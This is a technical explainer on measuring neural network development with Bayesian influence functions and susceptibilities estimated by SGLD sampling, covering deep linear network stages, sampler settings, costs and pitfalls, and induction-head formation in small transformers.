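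*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies attention heads that learn to copy, comparing a Bayesian theory of these heads with networks trained by Adam, a common optimizer. Bayesian sampling and training can give different results because, given unlimited time, a sampler with even a little noise escapes any local minimum, while gradient descent without noise can stay there forever. Theory and training agree in the paper because its training procedure filters out runs that got stuck at suboptimal minima. This filtering is reasonable for studying successful runs, but it removes the runs in which a Bayesian account would be wrong.

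Stages can also be explained without a posterior. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A network near a saddle improves slowly until it has moved far enough along a downhill direction, and then its loss drops quickly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this saddle-to-saddle dynamics and describes it as a result from the theory of deep linear networks, where gradient descent passes near a series of saddles and learns a more complex solution after each. Chen and colleagues suggest that singular learning theory may provide the general principle behind such findings. Nobody has fully established how saddle-to-saddle dynamics relates to the specialization of attention heads in realistic transformers.

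### A network with known stages

Lee and colleagues tested their predictions on a deep linear network because its stages can be calculated exactly. The task comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). The network receives one of eight objects, such as dog, cat, sparrow or pine, and must output that object's values on 15 features. The objects form a tree that first divides into animals and plants. Animals then divide into mammals and birds, and mammals into species such as dog and cat.

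The network has one hidden layer of 50 units and no nonlinearity, so its output is W₂W₁x for an input x. Lee and colleagues started from very small random weights and trained for 10,000 epochs, each a single step on all eight objects.

The task breaks down into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the objects with a pattern over the features. One mode, for instance, contrasts animals with plants and carries the features that distinguish them. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, finds the modes from the data and gives each one a strength s. The network's own strength g in a mode starts near zero at g₀ and grows toward s:

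g(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

The constant τ sets the time scale. The curve is S-shaped because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so both layers grow slowly while their weights are small. The solution comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). It is exact for special starting weights and an excellent approximation for small random ones. The stages result from depth and don't require nonlinearity, since a network with only one layer of weights follows an exponential curve and learns nearly all its modes at the same time.

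Setting g to s/2 and solving for t gives the time at which the network has half learned a mode:

t_half = (τ/2s) log(s/g₀ − 1)

To calculate the times, we need the strength of each mode. The number of features matches a tree in which one feature belongs to all eight objects, two belong to four objects each, four belong to two each, and eight belong to one each. In such a tree, the mode for what all the objects share has strength √15. The contrast between animals and plants has strength √7 (about 2.65), the one between mammals and birds √3 (about 1.73), and the one between dog and cat 1.

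With g₀ = 0.001, the animal–plant contrast reaches half its final strength at 7.88/5.29 = 1.49τ, and the mammal–bird contrast does so at 7.46/3.46 = 2.15τ. At 1.49τ, the mammal–bird contrast has reached only 9% of its final strength. Smaller starting weights delay the weaker contrast more than the stronger one without making either learning curve less steep, so the stages become more distinct.

### Influence while the hierarchy forms

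Lee and colleagues measured the dog's influence using the BIF, leave-one-out retraining (with the dog's input and output set to zero) and an analytic calculation. For the calculation, they worked out how a small change in the dog's weight alters each mode's strength and direction, and how those changes alter the network's output at time t.

The three methods also give similar curves for objects other than the sparrow. The dog makes the network worse on the pine while the network is learning to separate animals from plants. The dog still makes the network better on the cat after it has begun to make it worse on the sparrow. It makes the network worse on the cat only while the network is learning to tell the dog and the cat apart.

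Lee and colleagues also projected the network's hidden activations for each object onto a plane and drew their paths over training. The paths of animals and plants separate first, then those of mammals and birds, and then those of individual species. The dog's harmful influence on another object peaks around when the two objects' paths separate.

Lee and colleagues searched for the sampler settings that best matched retraining. They first narrowed the range by estimating the LLC, whose true value is known for linear networks. They then varied β from 10 to 10,000, γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and the step size from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻², and compared each resulting BIF curve with retraining. The published plot uses the best combination, β = 1,000, γ = 5,000 and a step size of 0.001. The correlation changed smoothly as the settings varied, so the match doesn't depend on one exact combination. The plot still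 shows a best case, and nobody can tune a large language model's sampler this way without the retraining runs that the BIF is meant to replace.

### What causes the peaks

A check of the signs shows that the two-phase argument can't explain the peaks of harm. In this network, the loss on object i is

ℓ_i = ½ Σ_k v_ik² (s_k − g_k)²

where v_ik is the object's value in mode k's pattern over the objects. When the network learns a mode, g_k rises toward s_k, so the loss on every object either falls or stays the same. The gaps Δ_i and Δ_j therefore never have opposite signs. The between-phase part of the covariance can't be negative, and it can only push the BIF down, toward help. Yet the peaks that Lee and colleagues match with the branching points are positive.

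The sampler also stayed too close to the checkpoint to reach another phase. To learn the mammal–bird contrast from nothing, the weights must move a squared distance of at least 2s, or about 3.5. At γ = 5,000, the penalty for moving that far is 2,500 × 3.46, or about 8,700. At β = 1,000, the improvement in fit offsets only about 1,500 of this. So before the network learns this contrast, the local posterior gives almost no probability to weights that have learned it. Lee and colleagues found that high γ and small steps, which keep the sampler close to the checkpoint, generally gave the best match with retraining.

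A simpler calculation accounts for the peaks. If the sampler stays close enough to the checkpoint for each loss to be nearly linear, the weights vary by about the same amount in every direction, with variance 1/γ. The BIF is then minus the product of the two losses' gradients, divided by γ. For two different objects in this network, that works out to

BIF(i, j) ≈ −(r_i · r_j)(h_i · h_j)/γ

where r_i is the error on object i, meaning its correct features minus the network's output, and h_i is its vector of hidden activations. If two objects have similar hidden activations, correcting the output for one also changes the output for the other. This helps if their errors point in similar directions and hurts if they point in opposite ones.

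The table applies this formula to the tree described above, with g = s for the modes the network has learned and g = 0 for the rest. Each entry is γ times the BIF.

| What the network has learned so far | Dog on cat | Dog on sparrow | Dog on pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all eight objects share | −0.54 | −0.06 | +0.42 |
| Also animals versus plants | −0.20 | +0.61 | 0 |
| Also mammals versus birds | +0.62 | 0 | 0 |

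The formula is only rough at the published settings, because the curvature of the loss is not negligible compared with γ. But it reproduces the signs that Lee and colleagues observed and the order in which harm peaks, first for the pine, then the sparrow, then the cat. In the second row, the network represents the dog and the sparrow alike, as animals. The error on the dog points toward the missing mammal features and the error on the sparrow toward the missing bird features, so correcting either one makes the other worse. The harm disappears once the network has separated mammals from birds.

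This also affects how to interpret the timing of a peak. In the two-phase argument, the BIF peaks halfway through the switch, when the phases are equally probable. In the linear network, a peak marks the start of a stage, because the harm is greatest when the network has finished learning one distinction and is about to learn the next. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' observation that peaks occur as the network begins to learn a new level.

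The damped classical influence function supports the local explanation. It uses only gradients and curvature at a single point, so it can't contain a between-phase part, yet its curves showed similar trends to the BIF's. The linear network is also an imperfect example of the Bayesian theory, because its data set contains the same eight objects throughout training, so n never grows. The free energy formula also assumes a local minimum in each phase, while a partly trained linear network passes near saddles. The experiment confirms that influence changes sign and peaks as a network moves between known stages, but this happens because the network's errors and representations change near each checkpoint.

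### Removing the dog for 100 epochs

To find out when the dog matters, which leaving it out from the beginning can't show, Lee and colleagues also removed it for only 100 epochs at a time. They started these gaps at intervals of 200 epochs. For each gap, they compared the loss with that of an uninterrupted run and added up the difference over the 100 epochs.

For the cat, removing the dog from the data was most harmful near epoch 3,000, where the dog's measured influence on the cat was most negative, and most helpful near epoch 6,000, where that influence was most positive. The same change to the data therefore had opposite effects at two points in a single run. The sparrow's critical period came earlier than the cat's, as expected from the order in which the network learns the levels of the tree.

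This is better evidence about timing than full retraining, because every run is identical to the original until the gap begins. It also removes an eighth of the data, whereas the BIF describes the effect of a very small change in the weight given to data. The agreement suggests that in this network the influence still correctly predicts the direction of the effect when the change is large.

The experiment tests less than the word "critical" might suggest. Lee and colleagues added up the loss only during the 100 epochs without the dog, so the results show only the immediate effect of leaving it out. They don't show whether a network that misses the dog at epoch 3,000 learns the cat later or less well in the end. To look for lasting effects of timing, Lee and colleagues gave induction patterns extra weight during different 500-step windows of a 3-million-parameter transformer's training.

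## Estimating the response at each checkpoint

Lee and colleagues compared the effects of those windows with the BIF at checkpoints of a run without extra weighting. To measure either BIFs or susceptibilities over training, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose the checkpoints.
2. Choose the probe data, meaning the tokens on which to record losses. Use the same tokens at every checkpoint, because otherwise a change in the sample can look like a change in the network.
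3. At each checkpoint, start several chains of SGLD. A chain is a series of small, noisy steps through weight space, guided by gradients on training text.
4. After every step, or every few dozen steps, record the loss on each probe token. Each record is one draw.
5. Compute the covariances over the draws in each chain, average them over the chains and reverse the sign.
6. Repeat with the same settings at the next checkpoint.

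Susceptibilities require steps 3 to 5 once for each component, with all other weights frozen, and once more with every weight free.

The probe data doesn't have to resemble the text that guides the chains. To study induction, Lee and colleagues guided the chains with the Pile but recorded losses on synthetic sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first. Only the repetition makes the second half predictable, and no two sequences share a token. If the losses on the second halves of two sequences rise and fall together, it is probably because the network uses the same copying mechanism for both.

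Probe data can also be used to check how noisy the estimates are. Baker and colleagues mix the probe text into the training text so that the mixture stays unchanged when the probe text is the training text itself. The true susceptibility is then zero, so any nonzero estimate is error.

### The sampler and its settings

At each step, SGLD updates the weights by

w ← w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √ε ξ

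Here ε is the step size, L_B is the average loss on a small random batch of training text, w₀ is the checkpoint and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for each weight. The gradient term moves the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. If ε is small and the chain is long enough, the chain visits each region of weight space roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior. The random batches also add noise, but it scales with ε while the Gaussian noise scales with √ε, so the Gaussian noise dominates when ε is small.

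The estimated response should depend on the inverse temperature β and the localization strength γ, because both are part of the local posterior's definition. At γ = 300, for example, a weight that has no effect on the loss typically differs from its checkpoint value by about 0.06, since its standard deviation is 1/√γ. The right value of nβ also depends on how the loss is computed, which matters when copying a value from other work. Baker and colleagues average the loss over the 1,023 predicted tokens of a context, so code that sums over those tokens needs an nβ 1,023 times smaller to sample the same posterior.

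Step size, chain length and the number of chains only control how the posterior is sampled, so a good estimate shouldn't depend on them. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), larger steps explore more but add bias and instability, while very small ones can keep the chain from moving, which gives an LLC near zero.

Some weights have much larger gradients than others, so a single step size rarely suits them all. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The usual method, RMSProp, keeps a running average V of each weight's squared gradient and replaces ε with ε/(√V + α), where the constant α keeps the denominator away from zero. Weights with small gradients take larger steps. The noise scales to match, so the sampler still targets approximately the same posterior.

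*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of local samplers, compared plain and preconditioned SGLD by estimating the LLCs of single attention heads at various checkpoints, with four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. Preconditioned SGLD gave more consistent curves over training and far fewer spikes in the loss. Its failures were also easier to notice, because it returned NaN ("not a number") when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong value.

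### Settings in published runs

Published settings differ by several orders of magnitude. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD on the 3-million-parameter transformer, with batches of 64 contexts. For per-token susceptibilities, they halved the number of draws and cut the batch to 16. Lee and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD on Pythia-14M, with batches of 64, and recorded losses on 600 sequences of 55 tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed per-token susceptibilities for the same model but took 55 steps between draws. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) estimated only LLCs, but its long chains and tiny γ make it a useful comparison.

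These settings can be compared by how many steps a chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient term is negligible. Each step then multiplies the distance from the checkpoint by 1 − εγ/2 before adding noise, so the chain needs about 2/(εγ) steps to settle. It settles faster in steeper directions. The last column gives this settling time without preconditioning.

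| Source | nβ | γ | Step size | Chains × steps | Settling time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 30 | 300 | 0.001 | 4 × 200 | 7 |
| Lee and colleagues | 256 or 1,024 | 500 or 1,000 | 0.000001 | 4 × 200 | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Gordon and colleagues | 3 (10 for the two largest models) | 300 | 0.00001 | 4 × 5,500 (Pythia-14M) | 670 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 8 × 4,000 | 4,000,000 |

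If each step yields a draw, the chains in the first row are about 30 settling times long. The chains in the third row are about 8 settling times long, before counting the speedup from preconditioning.

The second row is more doubtful. The preconditioner would have to enlarge the steps at least ten- to twentyfold for a chain of 200 steps to settle even once. Whether it does depends on the gradients and on α, which Lee and colleagues do not report for this run. They also kept the burn-in, the early part of a chain in which it is still moving away from its starting point. If the chains did not settle, the BIF describes a short random excursion from the checkpoint rather than the local posterior. It can still be useful because, as in the linear network, it roughly measures how well the gradients of two losses agree. But γ would then have little effect on the result, which is one possible reason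 Lee and colleagues found similar trajectories at all four combinations of nβ and γ.

In the last row, γ is too weak to matter within 4,000 steps, so the length of the chain limits how far nearly flat directions spread, even after the first 2,500 steps are discarded. With these settings, directions with a curvature below about 0.3 don't have time to settle. Completely flat directions do no harm, since they don't affect the loss.

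### What it costs

Suppose a researcher saves a checkpoint every 100 steps for 20,000 steps and takes 800 draws at each. The BIF then requires 200 × 800 = 160,000 draws. Susceptibilities for all sixteen heads of the 3-million-parameter transformer require seventeen sets of that size, or 2.72 million draws.

Each draw also requires the loss on every probe token. With 600 sequences of 55 tokens, the BIF alone requires computing 5.3 billion token losses, slightly more than the number of tokens Hoogland and colleagues used to train the 3-million-parameter transformer. Computing the loss on a token takes less compute than training on it, because it needs no gradient. A full table of BIFs between 33,000 tokens has about 1.1 billion entries and takes up 4.4 gigabytes per checkpoint. It is more practical to keep the recorded losses, which take up about 0.1 gigabytes, and compute only the averages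 one needs.

Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of susceptibilities at one checkpoint as

cost = m S (T + kF)

where m is the number of components, S the number of draws (around 100), T the time for a training step, F the time for a forward pass and k the number of probe data sets. A forward pass takes about a third of the time of a training step on the same data. With a dozen probe data sets, recording the losses therefore takes about four times as long as moving the weights. Taking a few more steps between draws is a cheap way to make the draws less alike.

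Estimating the response of the 3-million-parameter transformer took far more computation than training it. Baker and colleagues used ten A100 processors for about 20 hours each to cover 29 checkpoints, or about 7 processor-hours per checkpoint, while training took about 6 processor-hours in total. They say that estimates at roughly log-spaced checkpoints typically take about as much computation as training, but here they took over 30 times as much. Per-token susceptibilities at the final checkpoint took another 800 processor-hours for four training runs, or 200 per run. At that rate, covering all 29 checkpoints of one run would take 5,800 processor-hours.

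For larger models, Baker and colleagues report that measuring one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, both of which have 384 heads. At that price, measuring Pythia-1.4B at 29 checkpoints would cost around $145,000. Gordon and colleagues used 16 to 40 H200 processors at a time, depending on the model, for up to five days. They did not log exact usage, but 40 processors running for five days would give at most 4,800 processor-hours for Pythia-1.4B.

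Most of the expense comes from sampling each head separately. The BIF needs only one set of samples for the whole model. If the formula holds, that would cost about $13 per checkpoint for Pythia-1.4B with the same settings and probe data. Baker and colleagues mention preliminary work suggesting that sampling far fewer heads may be enough in larger models.

### Spacing the checkpoints

A signal can't reveal a change that begins and ends between two checkpoints. Baker and colleagues spaced their checkpoints roughly logarithmically, every 100 steps at first and every 10,000 near the end. This spacing suits early training, with 10 of the 29 checkpoints in stage LM1 of the 3-million-parameter transformer, but it leaves only 6 for the two stages in which the induction circuit forms (2 in LM3 and 4 in LM4).

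Lee and colleagues had the same problem with the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, which were too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show how induction developed. They retrained the model and saved it every 100 steps up to step 20,000. The new run used the same data in a different order and on different hardware, so its timing may differ from the public model's.

Saving a checkpoint takes much less compute than sampling from it, and the storage is modest. At four bytes per weight, 200 copies of a 14-million-parameter model take up about 11 gigabytes. It makes sense to save often, measure a sparse set of checkpoints first, and then fill in the stretches where the signal changes or where a change is expected for other reasons. Filling in only those stretches introduces a bias, because a dense series of noisy estimates has more sharp peaks than a sparse one. Peaks will therefore seem to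 cluster where the measurements are densest. Measuring one quiet stretch at the same density shows how many peaks noise alone produces.

### Data the network has not seen yet

For a sample that the optimizer has not yet used, the BIF is the derivative at weight 0. It is still minus a covariance, but the posterior that the chains explore does not depend on that sample.

Lee and colleagues use one source of text to guide the chains and an independent source for the text on which they record losses. This treats a probe token the same way at every checkpoint, so its influence doesn't jump when the optimizer reaches it. It also allows probe data that never occur in training, such as the random repeated sequences. With millions of samples, giving one a weight of 0 instead of 1 hardly changes the posterior, but it matters in a small data set like the one with eight living things, where each object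 contributes an eighth of the loss.

### Putting checkpoints on a common scale

A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, so the BIF can grow in magnitude even when two losses are no more closely related than before. If their correlation stays at 0.2 while both standard deviations grow from 0.05 to 0.1, the BIF quadruples from −0.0005 to −0.002. Lee and colleagues use correlations for their language models because they found them more stable than raw covariances and easier to follow over time.

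Correlations can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose two losses have a shared variance of 0.01 throughout training, and each also has independent variance that falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The covariance stays at 0.01, but the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Correlations can also hide a frozen chain, because dividing one tiny number by another can give an ordinary result. Plotting the standard deviations next to the correlations exposes both problems.

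A similar question arises for susceptibilities, because standardizing also divides each head's values by their standard deviation. If researchers do this separately at each checkpoint, every head has the same spread at every step. The standardized values then hide any growth in a head's responses, even a tenfold increase. Responses at early checkpoints may be mostly noise, and that noise looks as large on a plot as the later signal. Standardizing each checkpoint separately is suited to studying which tokens a head treats differently from others.

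To follow heads over training, Baker and colleagues instead stacked the values from all checkpoints and data sets and standardized each head's values once over the whole stack. This preserves growth in the responses, but the largest responses determine the scale, so small early changes may become hard to see. The mean is also weighted toward whichever stage has the most checkpoints. Adding a later checkpoint changes every earlier value, which is awkward when monitoring a run in progress.

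After standardizing each head, Gordon and colleagues also subtract each token's mean over all heads. This removes the response the heads share, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. The subtraction helps to distinguish tokens, but it would also remove a developmental change that affected all heads equally.

Including each token's correlation with itself, which is always 1, raises the average correlation for a group of tokens. In a group of 100 tokens, 100 of the 10,000 pairs are self-pairs. If different tokens have an average correlation of 0.02, including the self-pairs raises the group's average to about 0.03. The effect is stronger in smaller groups. It can also occur between two groups, because one token may belong to both, for instance as part of a word and as part of an induction pattern. Lee and colleagues exclude self-pairs in both cases.

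### Recognizing a bad estimate

A chain that is still drifting creates correlations between unrelated losses. Suppose two losses have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both rise steadily by 0.3 nats as the weights move away from the checkpoint. The shared trend alone gives them a correlation of 0.43. The BIF is then negative, as if upweighting either sample lowered the loss on the other. Plotting the average loss against the step number reveals the drift, as does comparing the first and second halves of the chain. Discarding a longer burn-in or running longer chains fixes the problem.

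When chains explore different regions, their mean losses differ, and the estimate depends on how one combines the chains. Baker and colleagues compute a susceptibility for each chain and average the results, which ignores differences between the chains' means. Lee and colleagues' pseudocode pools the draws from all chains first, which includes those differences. For example, if two losses are uncorrelated within each of four chains, but the chains' means for both losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, averaging gives a covariance of 0 and pooling gives 0.0125. Computing both requires no extra sampling, and a large gap between them suggests that the chains explored different regions.

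The gap may not be entirely error. If one chain has reached a different phase of the posterior, the pooled covariance includes some of the between-phase covariance that the theory of peaks depends on. But the size of this contribution is unreliable, because one chain out of four always gets a weight of 25%, whatever the true probability of that phase.

(Anyone who implements the pseudocode should change two details. It returns the covariance without the minus sign, and it stores draw t of chain c in column (c − 1)C + t, where C is the number of chains. The column should be (c − 1)T + t, where T is the chain length, or the chains overwrite each other.)

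#### Checkpoints far from a minimum

Chains that start from a checkpoint in mid-training tend to drift toward lower loss. If the loss is nearly linear around the checkpoint, the chain's average position moves by nβ/γ times the negative gradient. The average loss along the chain can then be lower than the loss at the checkpoint, which makes the LLC estimate negative.

A smaller drift is harder to notice because it lowers the estimate without making it negative. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a gradient with a norm of 1 lowers the LLC estimate by about 3. The LLC fell by only 1.57 in stage LM3, so a change in the gradient norm could in principle be mistaken for a stage of that size. The gradient norm, measured on a large batch, is therefore worth plotting next to any signal from early training. The problem may be worst at step 0, because an untrained network is surely not near a minimum. Baker and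 colleagues include step 0 among their checkpoints.

Raising γ or lowering nβ reduces the drift, but it also makes the sampler less sensitive to the shape of the loss. Consider one weight with the loss kw²/2, where k is the curvature. The true LLC is 1/2 for any positive k, but the estimate is

nβk / (2(nβk + γ))

This is close to 1/2 only if k is much larger than γ/nβ, which is 10 in Baker and colleagues' runs and 100 in Gordon and colleagues' runs on Pythia-14M.

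#### A change of scale mistaken for a change of structure

By the same formula, a change of scale can look like a new stage. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, raising the curvature from 10 to 20 raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.33, although the true LLC stays the same. If the loss became more sharply curved in many directions at once, the network's estimated LLC would rise without any new mechanism.

Covariances also depend on γ, because γ limits how far the weights can move. A change of scale tends to affect all heads and all kinds of data by a similar factor, whereas a new mechanism should affect some much more than others. Comparing the ratios between heads, or between groups of tokens, helps to distinguish the two. Another test is to repeat the measurement with a different γ, which will change the height of the curve but should leave a real boundary at the same training step.

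*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimated the LLC of a single trained model many times, changing only the sampler settings. The estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ at every step size tested. The paper concludes that estimates are difficult to compare exactly with theoretical values, and that comparing them with each other requires constant settings.

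#### Settings that suit only part of training

Keeping the settings constant also causes a problem, because settings that work late in training may fail early. A plain SGLD chain diverges if the curvature k in any direction makes ε(nβk + γ) exceed 4. With Baker and colleagues' settings, this happens when the curvature is above about 120, so a step size that works at one checkpoint becomes unstable at another where the loss curves more sharply. The usual sign is spikes in the loss, which will appear in only one part of training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses new settings for individual experiments to keep the sampler stable, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003. That is reasonable for separate experiments, but changing the settings within one training run can produce a jump that looks like a stage boundary.

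A better approach is to find settings that work at every checkpoint and keep them fixed. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* did this with a sweep over a small subset of its training runs and checkpoints. It plotted the LLC estimate against the step size ε and looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate doesn't change. This test works for ε because ε is not part of the posterior's definition, but γ is, so there is no reason to expect a plateau when varying it. The sweep should include checkpoints from early, middle and late training.

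Preconditioning makes a shared plateau easier to find, but a constant ε then no longer gives steps of constant size. If gradients shrink during training, the steps grow, so chains that haven't settled will travel farther at late checkpoints than at early ones, and their covariances will grow for that reason alone. This doesn't matter for chains that have settled.

### How precise the estimates are

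Successive draws are correlated, so 800 draws contain much less information than 800 independent ones. With Baker and colleagues' settings, neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.85 in nearly flat directions. About 12 draws then carry as much information as one independent draw, so four chains of 200 are equivalent to about 65 independent draws. The estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be about 0.12 above or below zero. With 100 draws per chain, as in the per-token runs, it would be nearly 0.18 above or below zero.

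Averages over thousands of token pairs are more precise, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs use the same draws of the weights. An unlucky set of draws therefore affects them all. Baker and colleagues repeated their analysis of per-token susceptibilities on ten random selections of 20,000 tokens from each data set and found little variation. They changed only the tokens, so this test doesn't show how much the results would change with new chains.

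Lee and colleagues applied a block bootstrap to the chains, which cuts a chain into blocks of consecutive draws, builds artificial chains by picking blocks at random, and recomputes the BIF for each. Keeping neighbouring draws together preserves their resemblance, which resampling single draws would destroy. They used 100 resamples to put a 90% interval around the BIF curve, so each end of the interval depends on only about five resamples. If the blocks are shorter than the settling time, the interval will be too narrow. The bootstrap also can't reveal an error that all the chains share, such as the drift at an early checkpoint. Running new chains with different random seeds at a few checkpoints tests sampling noise more directly, and running much longer chains tests for incomplete settling.

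### Calibration on linear networks

None of these checks shows that the sampler estimates the LLC correctly. To test this, researchers need a network whose LLC they can calculate. Deep linear networks work because their LLCs are known exactly, even though many different weights give the same output. The smallest example has two weights and the output w₂w₁x. If the target is x, any weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit it exactly, so doubling one weight and halving the other doesn't change the output. The LLC is 1/2, whereas a network with two independent weights would have an LLC of 1. A sampler that returns a value near 1 has failed to account for the curve w₁w₂ = 1, along which all weights fit equally well.

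Lee and colleagues calibrated their sampler against known LLCs on the linear network for the eight living things, and preconditioned SGLD did better than plain SGLD. Within a certain range, α and the rate at which RMSProp forgets old gradients made little difference, so they fixed both.

This calibration tests only the average loss. The BIF and the susceptibility are covariances, which a sampler may estimate badly even when it gets an average right. The calibration also has no noise from random batches, because the linear network trains on all eight objects at once. *From Global to Local* found the same advantages of preconditioning in deep linear networks and in attention heads, which suggests that a ranking of samplers carries over from one to the other. Particular values of ε or γ may not carry over. The true LLC is not known for attention heads, so the evidence there does not establish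 that the stable estimates are correct.

For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues had to choose settings in another way. For each token, they took the 30 tokens with the strongest influence on it and found the most common class among them, such as closing bracket or word ending, adjusting for how frequent each class is. They tested how well this class predicted the token's own class, and plotted the results from the combination of nβ and γ that predicted best. The test confirms that the BIF contains information about the text, but it favours settings in which tokens of the same class appear related, which is part of what the plots are meant to show. Baker and colleagues say that sampling quality is the main limitation of their method and that the effect of SGLD settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters of related tokens in Pythia-14M but only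 241 to 358 in larger models, and one possible cause they list is the difficulty of sampling more weights.

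## What the signals show while induction heads form

Both signals change markedly while induction heads form, even with imperfect sampling. Wang and colleagues followed susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter transformer. Lee and colleagues followed the BIF in Pythia-14M, first on its public checkpoints and then on a copy they trained themselves. Timing matters most for detecting a stage, because a signal that changes before the heads' attention patterns do could serve as a warning, while one that changes at the same time or later can only confirm what a measurement that needs less compute already shows.

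### Susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter transformer

For each of the sixteen heads, Wang and colleagues averaged the per-token susceptibilities of all tokens that complete an induction pattern. They did the same for seven other kinds of token, such as spaces, numbers and word endings, and plotted the averages over training, using about 2 million tokens. They counted a pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second follows the first at most 5% of the time and neither is very common, like "the" or the comma. The induction group therefore contains few tokens that the network could predict without copying.

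In both layers, the average for induction patterns is small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rises slowly until some point before step 10,000, when it starts to rise rapidly.

The average susceptibility for induction patterns rises as the network learns to copy, even though a negative susceptibility means that a head supports a token. The average can rise because it covers all the heads, most of which aren't part of the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues find that the circuit supports induction patterns while the rest of the network tends to oppose them. Suppose that in each layer the two heads that do the copying have a susceptibility of −0.5 for these tokens and the other six have +0.3. The layer's average is then (2 × −0.5 + 6 × 0.3)/8 = +0.1.

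The other heads may oppose an induction pattern because, by definition, its second token rarely follows the first in general. A head that predicts from word frequencies therefore raises the probability of other tokens, which in the Dursley example are those that usually follow "D". Weight changes that damage this head make those tokens less likely and "urs" more likely, which gives a positive susceptibility.

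The average could also rise for a purely arithmetical reason. The per-token susceptibility uses a token's loss minus the average loss, so each head's values must average to zero over all the training text. If the values for one kind of token fall, the average for the rest must rise. Wang and colleagues report that the susceptibility of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and newlines) starts to fall around step 1,000 in both layers. If these tokens made up 20% of the text and their average fell by 0.4, the average for all other tokens would have to rise by 0.1, even if the network had learned nothing about copying. The slow rise after step 2,000 could therefore be partly a side effect of what the network is learning about spacing.

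Two other summaries of the same data avoid some of this ambiguity. One is the size of the response, ignoring its sign. Gordon and colleagues expect the response to a pattern to be close to zero before the network has any structure for it, and to grow in magnitude as that structure forms. In the example with +0.1, the root mean square over the heads is 0.36, which shows a strong response that the average mostly hides. The root mean square could still grow for the arithmetical reason, though.

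The other signal is the contrast between heads, which isn't affected by side effects that move all heads equally. Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. The second direction separates the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. Among induction tokens, this direction accounted for 2.3% of the variance at step 9,000 and 6.4% at step 17,500. Nearly all the remaining variance lies along the first direction, which reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. The contrast between heads therefore grew mainly in LM4, whereas the average had begun to rise during LM2.

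The curves look similar in all four training runs that Wang and colleagues examined, especially for induction patterns in the second layer. The runs had different starting weights and data order, and the resulting networks used different heads for copying. Two of the networks have only one previous-token head and one induction head. The similarity across runs makes it unlikely that the rise is an accident of one run or one set of SGLD chains. However, the arithmetical effect would also repeat across runs, because all four networks learned from the same kind of text.

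### One timeline for the 3-million-parameter model

Researchers have measured the same transition in this model in several other ways. The induction score shows where a head attends, and the in-context learning score shows how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. K-composition measures how much an induction head uses a previous-token head's output when it searches for the earlier occurrence. Researchers calculate it from the two heads' weights, without text or sampling. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked it through training, and Wang and colleagues compare its curve with their own.

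| Measure | First change | Main change | What the researcher must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average susceptibility on induction patterns | slow rise from about step 2,000 | rapid rise that begins before step 10,000 | which tokens complete the pattern |
| K-composition | gradual rise from about step 2,000 | steeper from about step 8,500 | how one head can use another's output |
| Contrast between circuit heads and other heads | no figure given before step 9,000 | between steps 9,000 and 17,500 | which tokens complete the pattern |
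| Induction score | around step 8,500 | LM4 (steps 8,500–17,000) | where an induction head should attend |
| In-context learning score | around step 8,500 | LM4 | which positions in the text to compare |
| LLC | starts to fall at step 6,500 | rises during LM4 | nothing about the circuit |

The susceptibility starts to rise about 6,500 steps before LM4, or 13% of the whole run. This would be hard to use as a warning, because someone watching the run live would see only a slow drift from a small negative value, without knowing what would follow. The rapid rise is easier to recognize, but we can't tell from "before step 10,000" whether it started before or after the boundary at step 8,500.

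K-composition starts to rise at about the same time and takes almost no compute to calculate. The model has only 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head, so one could calculate it for all of them without knowing which heads will form the circuit. For this circuit, the average susceptibility gives no earlier warning than a measurement of the weights. The advantage of susceptibility is that it also applies to kinds of data whose mechanism nobody knows yet.

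The agreement on step 2,000 makes the early rise more credible. During LM2, the future circuit heads also begin to read from and write to a shared part of the network's internal state. The data are consistent with a circuit that assembles gradually for thousands of steps and starts to affect predictions strongly only in LM4. Plotting the circuit heads and the other heads separately from step 1,000 onward could help rule out the side effect from spacing tokens.

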